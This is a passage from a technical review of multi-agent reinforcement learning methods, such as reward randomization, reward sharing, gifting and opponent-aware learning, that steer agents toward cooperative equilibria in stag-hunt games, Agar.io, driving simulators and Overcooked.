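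The weights did not fully determine which of these hunts a pair learned, since the same weights could produce the waiting hunt in one run and the moving hunt in another. After selection and fine-tuning, RPG ended at the moving hunt in all three of its runs, each with a different random seed. Fine-tuning may not be the only reason, because picking the best of many pairs already favours one that has learned to chase.

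Agents trained with ordinary policy gradient learned to eat apples, and running the training many times in parallel from different seeds did not help. Tang and colleagues also tried several methods designed to make agents explore more widely, but none of them found the moving hunt. Random Network Distillation (RND) pays an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. DIAYN rewards a set of policies for behaving in ways that an observer could tell apart. MAVEN gives a team a shared random signal at the start of each episode so that its members can try an unusual plan together.

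Exploration bonuses do not address the agents' problem here. On such a small grid, agents soon visit every square and meet the monster many times, but without a partner that reliably turns up, they learn from the original rewards to stay away. A novelty bonus leaves those rewards in place and fades as the situation becomes familiar. Changing the reward weights can remove the penalty for meeting the monster alone, so the agents can keep meeting it until they learn to do so together.

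The closest thing to an outside replication is a study published a year later by Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, which reran RPG to compare it with a new algorithm. The two teams share one member, Yi Wu. The new algorithm trains one policy after another in the original game. If an episode looks too much like something an earlier policy would have done, the agents receive no game reward for it and get a bonus for acting differently. This approach doesn't require knowing which events the reward depends on. With 20 trained policies per method in Monster-Hunt, the results were as follows.

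| Method | Eating apples | Waiting in a corner | Waiting at an edge | Chasing the monster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward switching | found | found | found | found |
| RPG | found | found | – | found |
| MAVEN | found | found | – | – |
| RND, or restarts of ordinary training | found | – | – | – |

The rerun confirms the main result: RPG again found the chase, and none of the older methods did. MAVEN did better than the original comparison suggested, since it found a cooperative equilibrium, though not the best one. RPG missed the edge hunt, which differs from the corner hunt only in where the two agents stand. This is weak evidence that RPG can't find it. If one draw in ten led to the edge, 20 draws would still miss it about 12 per cent of the time. But waiting at an edge involves the same events as waiting in a corner, in nearly the same numbers, so no choice of weights on those events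 would favour one over the other by much, and RPG has to rely on chance to find one rather than the other.

### Escalation

In Escalation, the agents have more to lose the longer they cooperate. One square of the grid is lit. If both agents step on it at the same moment, each gets a point and a neighbouring square lights up. This repeats for as long as both follow the light. If one stops following after *L* joint steps, the other loses 0.9*L* points and the game ends. If both stop at once, neither loses any points.

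Following the light forever is an equilibrium, and so is following it for any fixed number of steps and then stopping together. An agent that expects its partner to stop after seven steps does best by stopping after seven steps too.

Each step is a small stag hunt. Suppose, to keep it simple, that the agents care only about the next step. Following is worth 1 if the partner follows and −0.9*L* if the partner stops, and stopping is worth 0. The threshold formula from the matrix game then requires the partner to follow with probability at least

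0.9*L* / (1 + 0.9*L*),

which is 47 per cent after one joint step, 82 per cent after five and 95 per cent after 20. Agents that look further ahead will accept somewhat more risk, because they also stand to gain the points from later steps. A newly initialized agent, though, picks one of its five moves more or less at random, so it follows the light about one time in five. An untrained partner therefore makes following a bad bet from the second step on, and ordinary training teaches the agents to give up early.

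RPG puts one weight on joint steps and another on the penalty. With weights of 1 and 0, the threshold is zero at every step and the agents learn to follow the light to the end. Tang and colleagues found that this draw alone gave full cooperation in the original game. Restoring the penalty does not undermine this cooperation, because a pair that never stops never incurs it, and an agent that stopped on its own would gain nothing and lose the points still to come. It would hurt a policy that sometimes slips, since one mistake late in the game heavily penalizes the partner.

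In the rerun by Zhou and colleagues, RPG was the only older method to find any cooperative equilibrium in Escalation. The second policy found by their own algorithm, reward switching, cooperated fully. They also tried a recent evolutionary method, which needs a human to specify what makes two behaviors different. For Escalation they had it sort policies by the number of steps the agents cooperate, and it found all ten of the equilibria it had room to store, while reward switching found 7.7 on average. The evolutionary method did poorly in a navigation task with randomly placed targets, even when it was given a description of which target the agent had approached. The human's description helped greatly when it matched the equilibria one to one, as in Escalation, but a person who can supply such a description already knows roughly what the equilibria are.

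### Agar.io

The third game is a simplified version of Agar.io, a popular online game in which players steer cells and grow by swallowing smaller ones. Large cells move more slowly than small ones, and a player with a large enough cell can split it in two. Tang and colleagues put two learning agents among small cells that run away when an agent comes near. These prey cells are faster than the agents, so one agent has trouble catching them alone, but two can surround them. To do this the agents must stay close together, which gives the larger one a chance to swallow the smaller for a big immediate gain.

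RPG randomizes two weights here. One sets how much an agent earns by eating its partner. The other sets what share of the partner's reward an agent receives in addition to its own, like the reward sharing that Peysakhovich and Lerer used in the stag hunt. In the original game these weights are 1 and 0, so eating the partner counts in full and the agents share no reward.

The researchers ran the game in two settings. In the standard setting, an agent gains reward as its mass grows and loses reward as it shrinks. In the aggressive setting, an agent isn't penalized for losing mass. The scores below are average rewards in the original game over three seeds.

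| Method | Standard setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| RPG | 4.3 | 8.9 |
| Parallel training from different seeds | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Exploration bonus (RND) | 2.8 | 3.2 |

In the standard setting, RPG earned only 13 per cent more than parallel training, but the agents' behavior changed much more. Tang and colleagues counted how often an agent caught prey while its partner was close by. Agents trained with the original weights did so 0.48 times on average, and agents that shared their rewards fully did so 2.2 times. The sharing agents also attacked each other more often, 0.53 times against 0.29. When one agent swallows the other, its gain equals the other's loss. These cancel out if the two pool their rewards, so they have no reason to attack or to avoid attacking.

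In the aggressive setting, an agent that eats another of mass *m* gains *m*, but the victim loses nothing, so two agents that share rewards both gain *m*. Full sharing, which had produced cooperation under the standard rules, now produced a strategy that the researchers call "sacrifice". One agent, too small to hunt well, goes to the larger one and lets itself be eaten. Joint hunting almost disappeared, at 0.03 catches on average. Cooperation returned when the weight on eating the partner was zero, with or without shared rewards.

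A third strategy appeared when eating the partner counted for half and the agents shared their rewards. The agents split into smaller cells and ate parts of each other without finishing each other off, which gave them both reward. The smaller agent then went away to hunt until it was large enough to split, and they started again. Tang and colleagues call this strategy "perpetual", after the perpetual-motion machine. It produced more reward than the other joint strategies from the altered games, but other runs with the same weights led to ordinary cooperation or sacrifice. Training only one pair per draw can therefore miss strategies that a set of weights can produce.

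The perpetual strategy also makes scores in the aggressive setting harder to interpret. The original weights in that setting still reward an agent for eating its partner and do not penalize the partner, so two agents can raise their total reward by passing mass back and forth. A high score may come from catching a lot of prey or partly from this loophole. The difference between 8.9 and 3.3 is good evidence that RPG reaches outcomes that ordinary training misses, but weaker evidence that those outcomes are cooperation in the everyday sense.

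Fine-tuning produced about half of the improvement over parallel training in this game. The best pair from the random-weight runs earned 6.0 before fine-tuning, 2.7 points more than parallel training, and further training in the original game added another 2.9. Training in the altered game had led the agents to a better kind of strategy, but they were still some way from the best version of it. For example, agents trained when eating the partner was worthless had no reason to learn when doing so would earn them more in the original game.

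### An agent that adapts to its opponent

The pairs that RPG doesn't select are useful too. Tang and colleagues used the strategies from the altered games as opponents for a new agent, trained in the original game. Each episode, the training program draws an opponent from this collection without telling the new agent which one it is. A fixed way of playing does badly against some of these opponents. An agent that always heads for the monster loses 2 points every time it meets the monster alone because the other agent is eating apples, and an agent that always eats apples misses the reward for hunting with a willing partner. To earn a high average score, the agent has to watch what the other agent does and respond accordingly.

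In Monster-Hunt, the researchers tested the agent with opponents they had not used in training. It hunted with opponents that hunted and went for apples when they did not. In Agar.io, they trained the agent against cooperative and competitive opponents, then replaced one kind with the other in the middle of a test game. The agent then switched from cooperating to competing, or the reverse.

The mid-game switch is the harder test. An agent could pass the Monster-Hunt test by classifying its opponent in the first few steps and never revising that classification. When the opponent changes halfway through, the agent must keep checking and abandon a conclusion that earlier evidence strongly supported. This matters most when a cooperative partner turns hostile, since an agent that is slow to notice will be close enough to be eaten.

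In both tests, the agent has to tell apart only a few very different opponents, such as a cell that hunts alongside its partner and one that tries to swallow its partner. When there are more opponents and the differences between them are smaller, a single network may stop adapting. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed this in a guessing game of 16 rounds. In each round, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and the other must guess the number or sit the round out. Each trained pair invents its own code, so a new guesser has to work out the code from earlier rounds.

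A guesser trained against a small pool of senders did about as well as a system that identified the sender's type and switched to a specialist. As the pool grew, the single guesser fell behind. It settled on a cautious strategy that was tolerable with every sender and didn't depend on which one it faced. Discovering more strategies can therefore make the adaptive agent worse at using any of them, unless the training method also improves. Ni and colleagues also trained agents in Overcooked, with partners produced by randomly altering the rewards.

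### What the researcher has to supply

RPG depends on someone choosing the right features. In the three games, that person knew that the danger was meeting the monster alone, being left on the lit square, or being eaten, and gave each of these its own weight. This gives the algorithm a large hint about which payoffs make cooperation risky, and a few random draws of the weights will then include one that removes the risk. The exploration methods in the comparison received no such hint, which partly explains their failure. Zhou and colleagues make this criticism of RPG, and their reward-switching results show that an algorithm can find the best equilibrium in both grid games without being given the reward's composition.

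Random weights also can't fix a feature that leaves out what matters. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with randomly weighted penalties for collisions, leaving the road and crossing a red light's stop line. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to drive round it by swerving into the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. A heavier penalty would only have made the detour more attractive.

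Their reward had no feature for stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs. The cars learned to stop when another vehicle was coming and otherwise drove through. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. No combination of the weights would have produced full stops at empty junctions, since none of them rewarded stopping there.

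Language models may take over some of this work. *Text2Reward* and *Eureka*, two systems described in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), turn a task description and the environment's code into a working reward function, and *Eureka* also revises its rewards based on training results. These systems look for one reward that teaches a task well, whereas RPG needs a list of events whose weights are worth varying, including events that the original reward makes unattractive. A language model given the game's code could probably propose such a list, at least for games as simple as these.

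Another weakness is that each method was run with only three seeds. The strongest possible result is that all three runs of RPG beat all three runs of its rival, which would happen by luck one time in 20 if the methods were equally good. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 8.9 against 3.3 in the aggressive setting. The 4.3 against 3.8 in the standard setting could be luck, and that comparison would need more runs to be convincing.

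The outcomes are also only approximate equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain from any change to its own policy, large or small. Policy gradient tries only small changes, so when it stops making progress, one can conclude at most that no small change helps much. To test a pair more thoroughly, a researcher could freeze one agent and train new partners against it from many starting points. If any new partner earned more than the old one, the pair was not in equilibrium. Even if none did, a better reply might still exist.

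Knowing how many equilibria are missing is harder still. In Monster-Hunt and Escalation, people can work out the main ones by hand and compare them with what was found, which is how the missing edge hunt was noticed. Richer games have no such list, and automatic measures of variety are a poor substitute. Zhou and colleagues applied one, with a maximum score of 1, to sets of four policies for a battle in the video game StarCraft II. Four policies from ordinary training, which looked identical to a human observer, scored 0.981. A set with two distinct strategies and a set with four both scored exactly 1. A unit that attacks and then moves differs at every step from one that moves and then attacks, although the tactic is the same. The researchers concluded that watching recordings of the games was still the best way to tell strategies apart.

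### Many policies or one

RPG trains a separate pair of agents for every draw of the weights, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of draws. The runs are independent, so with enough computers they can all finish in the time one takes, but the total computation stays the same. Trying every combination of five values per weight takes 5³ = 125 runs in Monster-Hunt, and would take nearly ten million with ten features. Random draws don't have to cover every combination, but the same number of draws covers a smaller share of them as features are added.

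Researchers have kept to this design where they need only a modest number of policies. *SPACeR* (2025), a study of simulated traffic, trained 22 separate self-play drivers with different reward weights on reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. Some drivers received a heavy penalty for a collision, some received none, and some received a small bonus. The resulting drivers ranged from very cautious to hostile, and the researchers could use them to test how well they evaluate driving software. This is the first phase of RPG without the other two. The researchers wanted the unusual drivers themselves, so it did not matter whether a driver rewarded for collisions would be in equilibrium under normal rewards.

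Tang and colleagues tried to save computing by training one policy for all the reward weights, but it did not reproduce the strategies that separate training had found. The network received the current weights as an extra input so that it could behave differently for each draw.

The same idea now works in driving. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car its own random reward weights and supplied these as input to the single network driving all the cars. Some cars prioritized avoiding collisions over almost everything else, while others mainly tried to stay in the middle of the lane. The researchers confirmed that changing the weights produced the intended variety. The cars still drove far worse than those of Gigaflow, the earlier system the researchers set out to reproduce. On one standard set of test routes, their better model completed 84 per cent of the distance, compared with 97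 per cent for Gigaflow, and the gap in rule-breaking was wider.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses the same approach with ten weights, which the training program redraws for every episode. Training ran for 100 billion steps and took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. For comparison, the researchers also trained a network without the extra inputs. But one network set its car's acceleration and steering, while the other set how quickly these change, so a difference in their scores could come from the extra inputs or from the controls.

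The shared policy may have succeeded on the road and failed in Tang and colleagues' games partly because of scale, since Sisask and colleagues' networks trained on between 57 and 630 years' worth of driving. The structure of the problem may matter more. A driver who minds collisions slightly more should leave slightly more room, so similar weights call for similar behavior, and what the network learns from one draw is useful for the next. In a stag hunt, a small change in the penalty can move the agents from one basin of attraction to another, where the right behavior is completely different. A shared network also has to learn what to do on both sides of that boundary. Until it does, each agent has an unreliable partner, so cooperating isn't worthwhile.

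## Other ways of changing payoffs to reach or select an equilibrium

Reward randomization makes large random changes to a game's payoffs and keeps the different strategies that result. Long before this, game theorists used randomness to predict a single outcome for each game. They added a very small amount and worked out which equilibrium remained. In a stag hunt with a heavy penalty for hunting stag alone, it is usually the one where both players hunt hare. Researchers in machine learning have since tried to make agents more likely to hunt stag, either by changing the payoffs deliberately or by changing how the agents learn.

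### Slight doubt about the payoffs

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied what they called global games, in which a random draw sets the payoffs and each player observes them with a small private error. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the error approaches zero, players who repeatedly rule out dominated strategies must play the risk-dominant equilibrium.

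The stag hunt in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), another paper by the same economists, shows why. Hunting hare gives a payoff of *x* whatever the partner does, while hunting stag gives 1 if both hunters do it and 0 otherwise. Hare is risk-dominant when *x* is above 0.5. Suppose *x* can take any value in a range that extends below 0 and above 1. In the notation of Oyama's lecture slides *Global Games* (2024), each player sees θ + κε, where θ is the true value (here *x*), ε is a random error and κ scales the error.

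A hunter who sees a value clearly above 1 hunts hare, because hare is then worth more than stag could ever be. A hunter who sees exactly 1 knows that the partner's reading is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so the partner will hunt hare at least about half the time. Stag is then worth at most about 0.5 and hare about 1, so this hunter also chooses hare. Both hunters can work this out, so the threshold for hunting hare falls, and the same argument applies at the lower value. The threshold stops falling at 0.5, where hare is worth no more than an even chance of a joint hunt. Similarly, hunters who see a value below 0 hunt stag, and the same reasoning extends this up to 0.5.

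The hunter at the dividing line always thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. The risk-dominant action is the better choice under that belief. In the main stag hunt from the earlier sections (4 for a joint stag hunt, −5 for hunting stag alone, 3 for hunting hare alone and 1 for hunting hare together), hare is risk-dominant, so slight doubt leads the hunters to choose hare.

Like a global game, reward randomization draws its games from a wide range, including some in which hunting stag always gives the higher payoff. But in reward randomization both hunters train on the same payoffs, so when the draw favours stag, both learn to hunt it. In a global game, neither hunter can be sure what the other has seen. A hunter chooses hare when it is clearly better, and one who sees payoffs slightly more favourable to stag also chooses hare, in case the other hunter does. This reasoning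 extends step by step to games in which hunting stag together would give both a higher payoff.

Van Damme and Carlsson defend this outcome with the example of a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is worthwhile only if the stranger is at least 90 per cent likely to accept, and van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

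The prediction is less certain for larger groups, because theories of equilibrium selection that agree for two players generally disagree for more. Suppose three hunters must all take part to catch the stag. A rule proposed by the economist Werner Güth selects hare when it pays more than 0.5. The threshold is about 0.38 under Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance, and about 0.33 when the hunters are slightly unsure of the payoffs. Van Damme and Carlsson also warn that different forms of payoff uncertainty can give very different results.

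### Rare mistakes

Randomness in the players' actions has a similar effect. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled a population whose members shift toward strategies that have been working, but sometimes switch at random. The random switches never stop, so no equilibrium is permanent, and the population spends most of its time at the one that is hardest to leave. In symmetric games with two players and two actions, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium (Yildiz, *Learning*, lecture slides). Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993, according to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008).

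The number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium explains why. Suppose 100 hunters play the main stag hunt against one another and normally choose the best response to the others' current choices. Stag is the better choice only if more than 6/7 of the others hunt it. If everyone hunts stag, 15 simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch the population to hare. If everyone hunts hare, switching to stag takes 86. If each hunter makes a mistake with small probability *e*, the probabilities of these two events are roughly proportional to *e*¹⁵ and *e*⁸⁶, so the second becomes negligible compared with the first as *e* shrinks.

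The wait can be extremely long. If each hunter has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake per round, 15 or more hunters make a mistake in the same round about once in nine trillion rounds. A population that starts at stag will in practice stay there, so the theory is a poor predictor of where a single training run ends.

The selected equilibrium also depends on how the players learn. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, studied agents that occasionally act at random and keep a running average of their past payoffs. Taking an action makes an agent more likely to repeat it, but the increase is smaller when the action earns less than this average. Chasparis derives conditions under which these agents settle in the long run on an equilibrium where no other outcome would be better for every agent, and applies the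 analysis to the stag hunt. Agents used to the payoff from hunting stag together reinforce hunting hare less, which can offset the advantage hare has from being safer.

### Noisy choices

In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium, which makes noisy choice part of the definition of equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form, in which each player responds to the other's probabilities by giving every action some probability but choosing better actions more often. In the most common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), where λ measures how precisely players respond to differences in payoff.

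In the main stag hunt, hunting stag is worth 7θ − 6 more than hunting hare when the partner hunts stag with probability θ. A symmetric quantal response equilibrium therefore satisfies

θ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(7θ − 6))).

At λ = 0, the hunters ignore payoffs and θ is 0.5. As λ increases, θ falls continuously toward hare and is already about 0.25 per cent at λ = 1. An equilibrium near stag appears only when λ passes about 4.4, where a one-point payoff advantage makes an action about 80 times as likely. Noise selects hare until λ reaches that level, after which the game has several equilibria again and choosing among them requires a further rule, such as following the path that started at λ = 0.

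None of these theories lets a designer choose the outcome, because the payoffs and the form of the noise determine it. A designer who wants the hunters to hunt stag has to change something else.

### Sharing rewards

One option is to make the agents care about each other's rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent prosocial if it maximizes

(1 − *s*) × its own reward + *s* × its partner's reward.

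A selfish agent has *s* = 0, and an agent with *s* = 0.5 values both rewards equally. When one hunter in the main game hunts stag and the other hunts hare, their rewards are −5 and 3, so an agent with *s* = 0.5 counts either role as −1. Hunting stag alone now looks less bad, and hunting hare while the partner hunts stag looks worse. In general, the threshold becomes

θ* = (6 − 8*s*) / 7.

This is 6/7 for a selfish agent and 2/7 at *s* = 0.5. It reaches zero at *s* = 0.75, when the agent has no reason to hunt hare whatever the partner does. This change is large, unlike the tiny perturbations in game theory, and always pushes in the same direction.

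Exact gradient ascent, the idealized learning rule that gave selfish hunters a 4.1 per cent chance of reaching stag, gives these results for agents with *s* = 0.5:

| Pair | Random starts that lead to stag | Result if both start at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 4.1% | Hare |
| One prosocial, one selfish | 36.7% | Hare |
| Both prosocial | 83.7% | Stag |

A single prosocial agent helps a great deal when starting points are random, but not when play starts at even odds between the two actions, as it typically does with new neural networks. The agent would then need *s* above 5/8 to lead a selfish partner to stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer avoid values above 0.5 because an agent with such a value may accept a loss larger than its partner's gain.

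In their own matrix experiments, which began from random policies, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. When five agents played stag hunts on a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chance of cooperating, but one prosocial agent had little influence when every agent was connected to every other. The researchers also tested a game in which five players choose how much effort to make, each incurs a penalty for their own effort, and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit. The agents coordinated poorly in this game even when all five were prosocial.

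In multi-step games, the effect of making one agent prosocial depended on how easily the pair could discover cooperation by chance. In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2 points. One prosocial agent helped in this game because agents acting at random already pick some mature plants, and if one agent waits, the other can easily learn to wait too. One prosocial agent made little difference in a grid game much like Monster-Hunt, where the stag chases the nearer agent. That agent usually meets the stag without its partner, so it learns to avoid the stag even if it is prosocial. When both agents were prosocial, each also had a reason to keep the other from meeting the stag alone.

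A designer can use reward sharing without describing the desired equilibrium, but has to know that the outcome with the highest total reward is also stable. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent. In the aggressive version of Agar.io, small agents trained with full sharing learned to let themselves be eaten. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that including a partner's reward makes an agent's own reward noisier when the agent barely influences the partner's, which can slow learning.

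### Gifts

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, tried to encourage cooperation while leaving the agents selfish. As well as choosing stag or hare, an agent could give 10 points of its own reward to its partner. In a one-move game, the giver loses 10 points and gets nothing in return, so no agent gives at equilibrium. The researchers proved that adding gifts leaves the game's pure equilibria unchanged. Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because untrained agents give them before learning not to.

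The table shows how often pairs of agents learned to hunt stag in 1,024 training runs per setting. The agents used a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The reward was 2 for a joint stag hunt and always 1 for hunting hare.

| Payoff for hunting stag alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
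| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone was most dangerous, and they had to be larger when the penalty was larger. The small drop in the mildest game could be due to chance. With four players, the improvement was slight, from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent.

A partner receives a gift whichever action it takes, so the gift adds the same amount to stag and hare and does not move the threshold. This counts against Wang and colleagues' explanation that gifts reduce the risk of hunting stag. In the policy-gradient calculations that accompany the experiments, the reward the giver loses is a better explanation. Giving lowers an agent's average reward, which makes both stag and hare without a gift look better than average. Policy gradient reinforces each in proportion to how often the agent already chooses it. A pair that begins by hunting stag more often than hare can therefore move toward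 stag even from below the threshold. The runs in the table used a different learning rule, so their improvement may have another cause.

Gifting needs no target equilibrium, but it does need an environment in which agents can transfer rewards.

### One policy for many degrees of concern

Reward sharing fixes how much each agent values the others' rewards, whereas *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) randomizes it. At the start of each training episode, the program sorts the agents into random groups and draws random weights for how much each agent values the rewards of the others in its group. Each agent sees these weights with random error and knows how large its errors tend to be. A single policy learns to play under all the different weights. In the test, every agent is selfish and sees the weights without error, which restores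 the original game.

Baker first used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts ten rounds on average. An agent that cooperates always loses 2 points and gives its partner 4, so even in a single round, an agent that puts more than a third of its weight on its partner's reward should cooperate. During training, only some partners pass this threshold. An agent with an unreliable reading of the weights can learn more from its partner's actions.

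Agents trained only with selfish rewards always defected, whereas Baker's agents cooperated with each other and defected against a partner that always defected. This reciprocity appeared sooner with more uncertainty in training. Reciprocity never appeared when agents in a group shared their rewards almost equally and knew this for certain.

When three agents took turns playing, the policy also learned to judge a partner by how it had treated another agent. Agents that had only watched usually defected against a known defector and cooperated with a known cooperator at their first meeting. They tracked reputations less reliably over a longer series of games.

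The results extended to a game that contains a stag hunt. Each of five agents can choose a partner or sit the round out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gets 1. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing, while Baker's agents formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode. In a physical simulation with three agents and enough food for two, the same agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, because the other two kept it away from the food. Pairs that Baker assigned in advance controlled the food more consistently, so the method had not found the best strategy available.

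Private errors about payoffs lead players to choose hare in a global game, but they helped Baker's agents cooperate. Those agents play many rounds, so they can test a partner and respond to what it does, and their errors are large. Baker also points to an older economics result about the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. If a player is unsure whether the other likes to cooperate, both may cooperate for much of the game, even though two players known to be selfish would always defect.

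Baker's method produces one policy that adjusts to its partner, without the second round of training that RPG needs to build an adaptive agent. But unlike RPG, which trains pairs separately, it doesn't give researchers a collection of strategies to compare, so they could miss a better equilibrium. They don't have to specify the desired equilibrium in advance, although Baker's weights were never negative, which tilts training toward cooperation. When Baker later allowed agents to value another agent's losses, they learned to track reputations more reliably.

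### Leaving the reward alone

A learning rule can also favour an equilibrium without changing the rewards. Shcherbinin and colleagues enlarged the stag basin with an update that adds a term for the partner's anticipated learning. In a stag hunt, this term never points toward hare, because when one hunter hunts stag more often, the other has a stronger incentive to do the same and never has a lower expected payoff as a result. At θ = 0.5 in the main game, for instance, each increase of 0.1 in the partner's θ raises a hunter's expected payoff by 0.55 points. This explains why no starting point on their grid changed from stag to hare.

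The researchers separated this term from another that anticipates the agent's own future learning. They measured how often the agents learned to cooperate across 100 runs of each method.

| Learning rule | Stag hunt | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Anticipates its own learning | 27% | 8% |
| Anticipates the partner's learning | 42% | 32% |
| Anticipates both | 42% | 37% |

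Almost all of the improvement came from anticipating the partner rather than from taking larger steps. Ordinary policy gradient still reached stag from only 27.2 per cent of starts when the researchers enlarged its steps to match the new rule's. Giving the extra term more weight raised the new rule's share to 62.8 per cent.

The extra term does not vanish at an equilibrium, so agents that keep using it may settle slightly away from one. The researchers propose switching it off once the agents have entered the right basin. This worked in the stag hunt, but in Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, where they switched it off after a fixed time, none of the 25 pairs succeeded.

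This update does not specify which equilibrium to reach. The researchers named a target only to count successes. Someone still has to decide when to switch off the extra term, and they suggest basing that decision on the rate of cooperation or the total reward. The theory guarantees a larger basin of attraction for the target only where the extra term points toward it, which it may not do in other games.

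Gonzales and colleagues instead changed how averse the agents are to risk. Their agents make noisy choices, as in a quantal response equilibrium, and give extra weight to cases in which the partner fails to cooperate. The researchers trained them in a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, with hares near the starting points and stags in the corners. Each agent collects a stag or a hare and then meets the other to receive a payoff. Each gets 4 if both bring stags and 2 if both bring hares. If they bring different animals, the one with the stag gets 0 and the one with the hare gets 2.

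Some pairs learned to hunt stag, for a team return near 60, and others learned to hunt hare, for a return near 20. A setting called τ controlled the difference, but the paper uses it inconsistently. In its formulas, a larger τ means more risk aversion. Applied to these payoffs, they give a threshold for hunting stag of

θ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2τ)),

which rises from 0.5 when τ is close to 0 to 0.88 when τ is 1. A larger τ should therefore favour hare. In the experiments, pairs with τ of at least 0.5 hunted stag and pairs with τ of at most 0.05 hunted hare, and the paper describes the low-τ agents as the more risk-averse. This description fits the results better, since agents trained without risk aversion also learned to hunt stag. The τ in the experiments thus appears to run in the opposite direction from the τ in the formulas.

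The experiment's evidence is also limited because each setting had only one training run. The paper calls hare the risk-dominant choice, but without risk aversion the threshold for these payoffs is exactly 0.5, so neither action is risk-dominant. Hares may have been the safer choice in practice because they were near the starting points.

This method doesn't need a description of the desired equilibrium either, but whoever sets τ in effect chooses between a higher return and protection from an unreliable partner. When the researchers made one agent sometimes act wrongly, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters lost a much larger share of theirs. The two pairs started from very different returns, however, and a pair that earns 60 would have to lose two-thirds of its return before it did worse than a pair that earns 20.

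## Randomized hidden rewards as models of human partners in Overcooked

The methods described so far change payoffs to bring agents to a better equilibrium of the game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) instead randomizes rewards to train an agent that can help people, who may care about things other than the score. Its method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), trains a population of partners under randomly weighted rewards, then trains one agent to work with all of them. Three of HSP's developers had also worked on RPG.

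### A kitchen with two recipes

Yu and colleagues built an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup earns 20 points, but a soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the quicker way to score.

The researchers first tried Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent against a population of self-play policies. Every policy in the population learned to cook onion soup, and so did the agent. When its partner started filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions and ruined the soup.

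In the stag hunt, training misses the equilibrium that gives every player the highest reward. In Distant Tomato, training finds the highest-scoring strategy every time, but no partner in the population plays a lower-scoring strategy that some people use. More random seeds would not produce such a partner, because every partner is trained to maximize the same score.

### How HSP builds its partners

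HSP trains its partners in pairs. One player, with policy π_w, maximizes a hidden reward *R*_w that only it can see. The other, with policy π_a, maximizes the task reward *R*_t, which is the ordinary score. If *J*(π_a, π_w | *R*) is the expected total of reward *R* when the two play together, the pair is in equilibrium when

*J*(π_a, π_w | *R*_w) ≥ *J*(π_a, π′ | *R*_w) for every alternative π′, and

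*J*(π_a, π_w | *R*_t) ≥ *J*(π′, π_w | *R*_t) for every alternative π′.

As in RPG, the hidden reward is a weighted sum of game events. In the onion-only kitchens, the researchers randomize six feature weights, which gives 216 combinations. For example, putting an onion in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10, and the ordinary score has a weight of 0 or 1, so about half of the partners ignore it. Distant Tomato has 11 weights and 34,992 combinations. For each kitchen, the researchers train 36 pairs, each with its own random weights.

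Many of the resulting partners behave alike, since one policy can be optimal under many sets of weights. To remove near-duplicates, Yu and colleagues count how often each event happens on average when a partner plays with its training teammate. They divide each count by the highest count for that event, so that frequent events don't dominate. The distance between two partners is the sum of the differences in these scaled counts. They start with a random partner and repeatedly add the one with the largest total distance from those already selected, until they have 18.

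This rule can still keep near-duplicates at the extremes. Suppose the partners differ in only one event, and the selection already contains partners with scaled counts of 0, 0.01 and 1. A partner at 0.99 adds a total distance of 1.98, while a partner at 0.5 adds only 1.49. The rule therefore picks the partner at 0.99, which is nearly identical to the one at 1, over the only partner in the middle.

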